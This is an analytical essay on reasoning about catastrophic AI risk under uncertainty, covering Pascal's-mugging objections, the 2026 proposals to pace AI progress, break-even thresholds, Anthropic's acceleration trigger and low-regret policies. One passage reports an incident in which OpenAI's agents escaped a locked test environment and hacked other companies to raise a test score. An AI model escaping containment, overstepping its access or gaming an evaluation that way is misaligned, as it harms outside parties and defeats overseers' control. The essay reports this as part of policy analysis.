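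But the correction can't establish a risk on its own. In the low-risk cases, nearly the whole result comes from the 1% risk assumed if the argument is flawed, and the correction gives no reason to choose 1%. If that risk were one in a million, the first row would give only two in a billion. Bostrom's mugger exploits this gap when he reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". Pascal's fallibility doesn't show how likely the magic is if he has made a mistake. For AI, the number has to come from other evidence, such as expert forecasts or measurements of how AI systems behave.

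### What can go wrong with the multiplication

Critics doubt that anyone has such evidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence, and that a crowd of experts with the same biases cannot replace rigorous evidence. The estimates can also be very unstable. In the tournament organisers' survey, the public's median fell from 2% to one in 30 million, which raises the cost of saving a life in the worked example from $625 to $375 million. There is even less evidence for the assumption that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk.

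Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the decision, because governments still have to spend the money or keep it. They don't need an exact probability. In the example, they need to know only whether the risk is above or below one in 300. That helps someone whose plausible range runs from 1% to 10%, but not someone who can't rule out either one in a million or 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory.

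Another objection is that the same reasoning would justify preparing for every imaginable disaster. With finite stakes, it doesn't, because the disasters can be compared. Kosonen estimates that a $10,000 donation would reduce the chance of extinction this century by one in 10 billion if it went to AI safety, one in 50 trillion for pandemic prevention and one in 33,000 trillion for asteroids. On these rough figures, a donation to AI safety reduces the risk 5,000 times as much as one to pandemic prevention. But if infinite stakes are allowed, every action with some chance of helping has infinite expected value, so the calculation can't rank one above another.

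Large finite numbers can also justify terrible sacrifices. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is worth as much as saving 100 million people. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, warns that a dogmatic believer in the importance of the far future would willingly sacrifice people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. Most people would reject such a trade because they think it is wrong to harm some people for a larger expected benefit to others. Someone who holds that view can still support the $1 billion programme, which harms nobody directly and doesn't depend on the far future.

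A programme might also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that open development could make AI safer by letting more people find and counter threats, so restricting it could backfire. Suppose the programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls by four fifths, and at a risk of 1% the cost per life saved rises from $1,250 to $6,250. If the chances were reversed, the programme would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented. Counting future people wouldn't change that, because it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

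Thorstad, who also disputes the intelligence explosion itself, has a different objection to the largest numbers, which is that saving humanity from one disaster is worth less if another is likely to follow. Kosonen mentions Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity, having survived this one, could expect to last about five more. With a constant population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years, that is about 69 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶. The programme would still save lives for about $145 each if the risk from AI were 1%. If the risk were one in a million, it would cost about $1.5 million per life, and malaria nets would again be the better choice.

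Defenders answer that this may be an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. They don't need to be sure of this, because even a 1% chance of a future with 10¹⁶ people adds 10¹⁴ expected lives, which brings the cost at a one-in-a-million risk back down to $1,000. Thorstad criticises this kind of reasoning in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. One defender he quotes suggests that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a stupendously large population would dominate the calculation, and that any chance of infinitely many happy minds would make the expected number infinite. This is a form of Pascal's mugging in which the huge payoff comes from computers instead of magic. The argument from a 1% chance is more credible, but only if there is evidence for the 1%.

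### Planning for being wrong

Dan Williams makes a case for preparation that doesn't involve multiplying probabilities by future populations. He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly, don't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, and don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. They can still doubt that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, partly because such extreme events are rare. But Williams knows of no decisive argument against forecasts of such a transformation, so he wants collective decisions to allow for the chance that they are right.

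The lack of a decisive refutation would not be enough by itself, since nobody can decisively refute the mugger either. Williams also cites positive evidence: METR's measurements, AI's results in mathematics, the forecasters' record on capabilities, and the number of well-informed people who take the prospect seriously. This evidence doesn't establish that superintelligence is close, but it makes odds like one in 10 quadrillion unreasonable. If the forecasters are wrong only about speed and scale, as he suspects, societies still have to prepare for powerful AI but have more time to do so.

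Sceptics can prepare for the possibility that they are wrong without acting as if the forecasters were right. Someone who gives the forecasts a 5% chance of being right should accept a precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the harm it would prevent if they were. A precaution that would also be useful in a slower transition is worth paying more for.

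## How to plan when forecasters disagree: the 2026 pacing proposals

In 2026 several groups in or close to the AI industry proposed "pacing", or controlling how fast AI improves. Employees of the leading companies asked for tools that would make it possible to slow down later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants an international agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Governments have to respond while forecasters disagree about whether a fast takeoff will happen.

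### What the proposals ask for and assume

The employees published their letter on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and legal tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. As *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out, they didn't ask anyone to slow down now. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. A week before the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity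 test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause model training.

People can support the letter without assuming much about takeoff, as long as they think that a dangerous acceleration is possible and that the tools would take too long to build once it began.

Amodei assumes more, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable,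 partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

Anthropic has already adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a 14-day wait that could grow over time. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

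A waiting period slows a takeoff in which each new model builds its successor. In the case that worries Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. If every doubling needs a new model, none can be shorter than the wait. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take under that assumption.

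| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 months |
| 14 days | 17.6 months |
| 60 days | 24 months |
| 90 days | 32 months |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make almost no difference, because only the tenth doubling would otherwise be shorter than that. A 90-day wait would nearly double the total time, and more than double it if developers made no progress with their older models in the meantime. It would also rule out a mathematical singularity. But a company could respond by making each new model a bigger improvement on the last.

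The AI Futures Project's proposal assumes the most. In *AI 2040*, the scenario the group published in July, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in the announcement post, also titled *AI 2040*, that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They call this course Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies would make all their AI research public, and dozens of them would catch up with the leaders. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, both countries would move their AI chips to data centres that the other side can inspect, then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of top human geniuses and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

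Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly training AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second estimate assumes that computing power is a serious bottleneck. If AI researchers can get by with few large experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, a small hidden stock of chips is more dangerous. Plan A therefore makes sense only if takeoff is close enough to justify the agreement and dependent enough on hardware for inspectors to control it. Alexander accepts the first condition, writing that if AI will merely produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything".

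### When a plan is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how probable a disaster must be before a plan is worth adopting:

act if p > C ÷ (L × f)

Here p is the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, C is the cost of the plan, L is the loss the disaster would cause, and f is the share of that loss the plan would prevent. If the plan costs 1, the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and the plan would prevent one tenth of that loss, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. If p is below 1%, the plan costs more than it is expected to save.

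The threshold changes if the plan might fail, do harm or bring other benefits. The table uses invented figures and keeps the loss at 1,000.

| Plan | Net cost | Average share of loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Has a 50% chance of achieving nothing | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Has a 60% chance of preventing a tenth of the loss and a 40% chance of adding a twentieth | 1 | 4% | 2.5% |
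| Works, but delays benefits worth 4 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Works, and brings other benefits worth 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If those were the relevant probabilities, the two groups would disagree about the plan in the first row. Both would reject the plan that delays benefits worth 4 and accept the one with other benefits. So a dispute about probability matters only for plans whose threshold lies between the two estimates.

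Unlike the other plans, a plan that does more harm than good on average becomes a worse idea as the risk rises, so the people who fear AI most have the strongest reason to ask whether their preferred plan could backfire.

The rule is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and the share of the loss prevented is probably the hardest to estimate, because no government has ever tried to pace AI. The rule is also meant for moderate probabilities, since with tiny ones it leads to the same absurdities as Pascal's mugging.

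### Acting now or waiting for a signal

In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

One response is to take precautions now and accept that the effort may be wasted. Plan A is a very large-scale precaution. Another response is to agree on a trigger, a measurement that sets off a specific response if it passes a threshold. A trigger avoids wasted effort when the danger never develops, but it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

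The trade-off depends on how good the signal is. The table shows the expected benefit minus the expected cost for the plan with a cost of 1 and a threshold of 1%. The figures are for a trigger that would go off in 80% of cases where a disaster was coming and in 5% of cases where none was. If the trigger goes off late, the plan is assumed to prevent only half as much.

| Probability of disaster | Act now | Wait for a timely trigger | Wait for a late trigger |
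|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 7.9 | 3.9 |

If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, acting now is a waste, but even a late trigger is worthwhile. At the experts' 3%, a timely trigger is slightly better than acting now, and a late one is much worse. At 10%, acting now is better than waiting for either trigger, because this signal misses a fifth of the disasters. People with very different forecasts could support the same trigger, as long as it works in time.

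### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety commitments to what its models can do, provides a real example of a trigger with its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research is causing the acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

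Observers soon disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of its risk report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR found in November that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read the policy and METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

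The wording allows all these answers. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the past year with a period that may have been unusually slow. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, which could give a lower figure. The policy also leaves unclear how much of the doubling AI must cause. METR guesses that AI alone made progress only about 1.7 times as fast, but the whole acceleration could still be "plausibly attributable" to AI.

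Even a perfectly worded trigger would leave open who bears the burden of proof, and that choice affects when the trigger is set off far more than small changes in wording do. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes two. Assuming the same relative uncertainty, a measured pace of about 1.4 would set off the trigger if Anthropic had to act unless the whole interval lay below two. If it had to act only when the whole interval lay above two, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.5.

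Another problem is that METR published its finding 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made about seven months of ordinary progress in that time. The delay was also longer than the longest wait Amodei proposes, so a law that relied on this kind of assessment might begin the wait after the stronger model had already done much of its work.

And the measurements are getting worse. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Models scored too well for the tests to distinguish them. Kinniment and colleagues mention the same difficulty in the title of their November update. Interpretation is also a weakness. Anthropic had concluded in February that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in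 the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The missed signal may not have caused harm. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a threshold that the company writes, measures and interprets, using evidence it can keep secret, is a weak basis for a law. A better threshold would have several steps, for example at 1.5, 2 and 3 times the earlier pace, with small responses to the first and large ones to the last. An outside evaluator would decide when AI had reached each step, and the company would have to act if the evidence was unclear.

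### Measures that help under every forecast

A third approach is to look for measures worth having whether or not a takeoff comes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They therefore require every measure to have low costs or clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. The measures also must not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

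Many of their recommendations would produce better information about AI. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. They support whistleblower protections and a proposed rule requiring companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They want companies to publish more about how AI improves, but would limit any legal duty to disclose to information about managing risk. They also recommend technologies that help society withstand disruptions caused by AI. Stronger defences against hackers, for instance, are useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI agent.

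These measures have low thresholds under the break-even rule because they bring other benefits. On their own, however, most would prevent only a small share of a very large loss. Reporting that an AI system has escaped, for instance, doesn't recapture it. Part of the measures' value is that they make stronger action possible later, such as an agreement to limit only the most dangerous research. Such an agreement requires each country to check what the other's chips are doing without seeing its secrets. Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this problem. They warn that without technology for these checks, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing.

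Some measures on their list depend on the forecast. They want to extend America's lead over China, which would buy time to manage the risks and strengthen the US position in negotiations. Plan A would instead open up research so that companies in other countries can catch up, because it treats a secret race as the main danger. Whether a measure looks safe or reckless may therefore depend on whether someone worries more about Chinese AI or about the race itself.

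Smith suggests that the possibility of an intelligence explosion is the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. The break-even rule gives him some support, because it uses the probability of a disaster, not of an explosion. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% if there is an explosion and 1% if there isn't. Then the total risk is 1.2% for someone who gives an explosion a 5% chance, 1.8% at 20% and 3% at 50%. All three people should accept a plan that breaks even at a 1% risk of disaster, even if they still disagree about the chance of an explosion, provided that the plan works equally well in both cases.

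But an explosion would change which measures work. If AI improved a thousandfold in a year and a half, a committee that met twice a year would be useless, and a trigger that took four months to interpret would be nearly useless. Smith's point is strongest for security and incident reporting, and weakest for the waiting period, which has little purpose unless AI is improving AI. Even there, forecasters who disagree about an explosion don't always disagree about policy. Narayanan, who sees no sign of an imminent explosion, also considers a fully closed loop of self-improvement a good target for regulation.

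### The costs of overreacting

Plans to slow AI could concentrate power. Two governments would enforce Plan A by controlling the supply of advanced chips and deciding how capable anyone's AI may become. Plan A argues that the present race is worse, since it could leave a handful of people, or even one, in control of the only superintelligent systems. That is a good argument if superintelligence is near. If it isn't, the agreement would create powers of surveillance and control to prevent a distant danger, and governments rarely give up such powers easily.

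Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if faster progress would prevent 1% of those deaths, a 90-day delay would lead to about 150,000 more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, that delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 54,000. But if advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths and would have to lower the risk by almost four percentage points. People who expect the most from AI therefore have reason to think both that the danger is larger and that we would lose more by delaying. Alexander responds that progress in Plan A's slower world would still be very fast, with a cure for cancer by 2035.

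He also thinks a slowdown could last too long. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. Meanwhile, other risks that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would continue. He therefore prefers a delay of a decade or two to one of fifty years.

Another objection is that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar worry, although he wants regulation. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes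 to slow.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A required wait before using a much stronger model mainly restricts the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 may well be Anthropic. But if every company has to wait equally long, the leader keeps its lead. A law could reduce the advantage by covering only the most capable models and leaving the decisions to officials or evaluators whom the companies don't pay.

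Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing, since a technology that might end the world would also seem powerful enough to invest in. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic gave such a warning only days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were all joining a "hype train". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November plan. That is consistent with the critics' suspicion, although investors may have welcomed lower risk rather than greater power. However, delaying a model by six weeks gives competitors time to catch up, which counts against the marketing explanation. Whether AI progress has accelerated doesn't depend on the companies' motives, but those motives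 are a reason to want outsiders to measure it, as METR did, and to want less of the evidence redacted.

The last objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about catastrophic ones.

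This is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, companies and charities, whose time and money are limited. Members of Congress who spend a month on speed limits for AI research can't spend that month on rules for hiring software. The objection therefore applies more to expensive plans with a single purpose than to incident reporting or outside testing, which can also uncover fraud, discrimination and security flaws in systems people use today.
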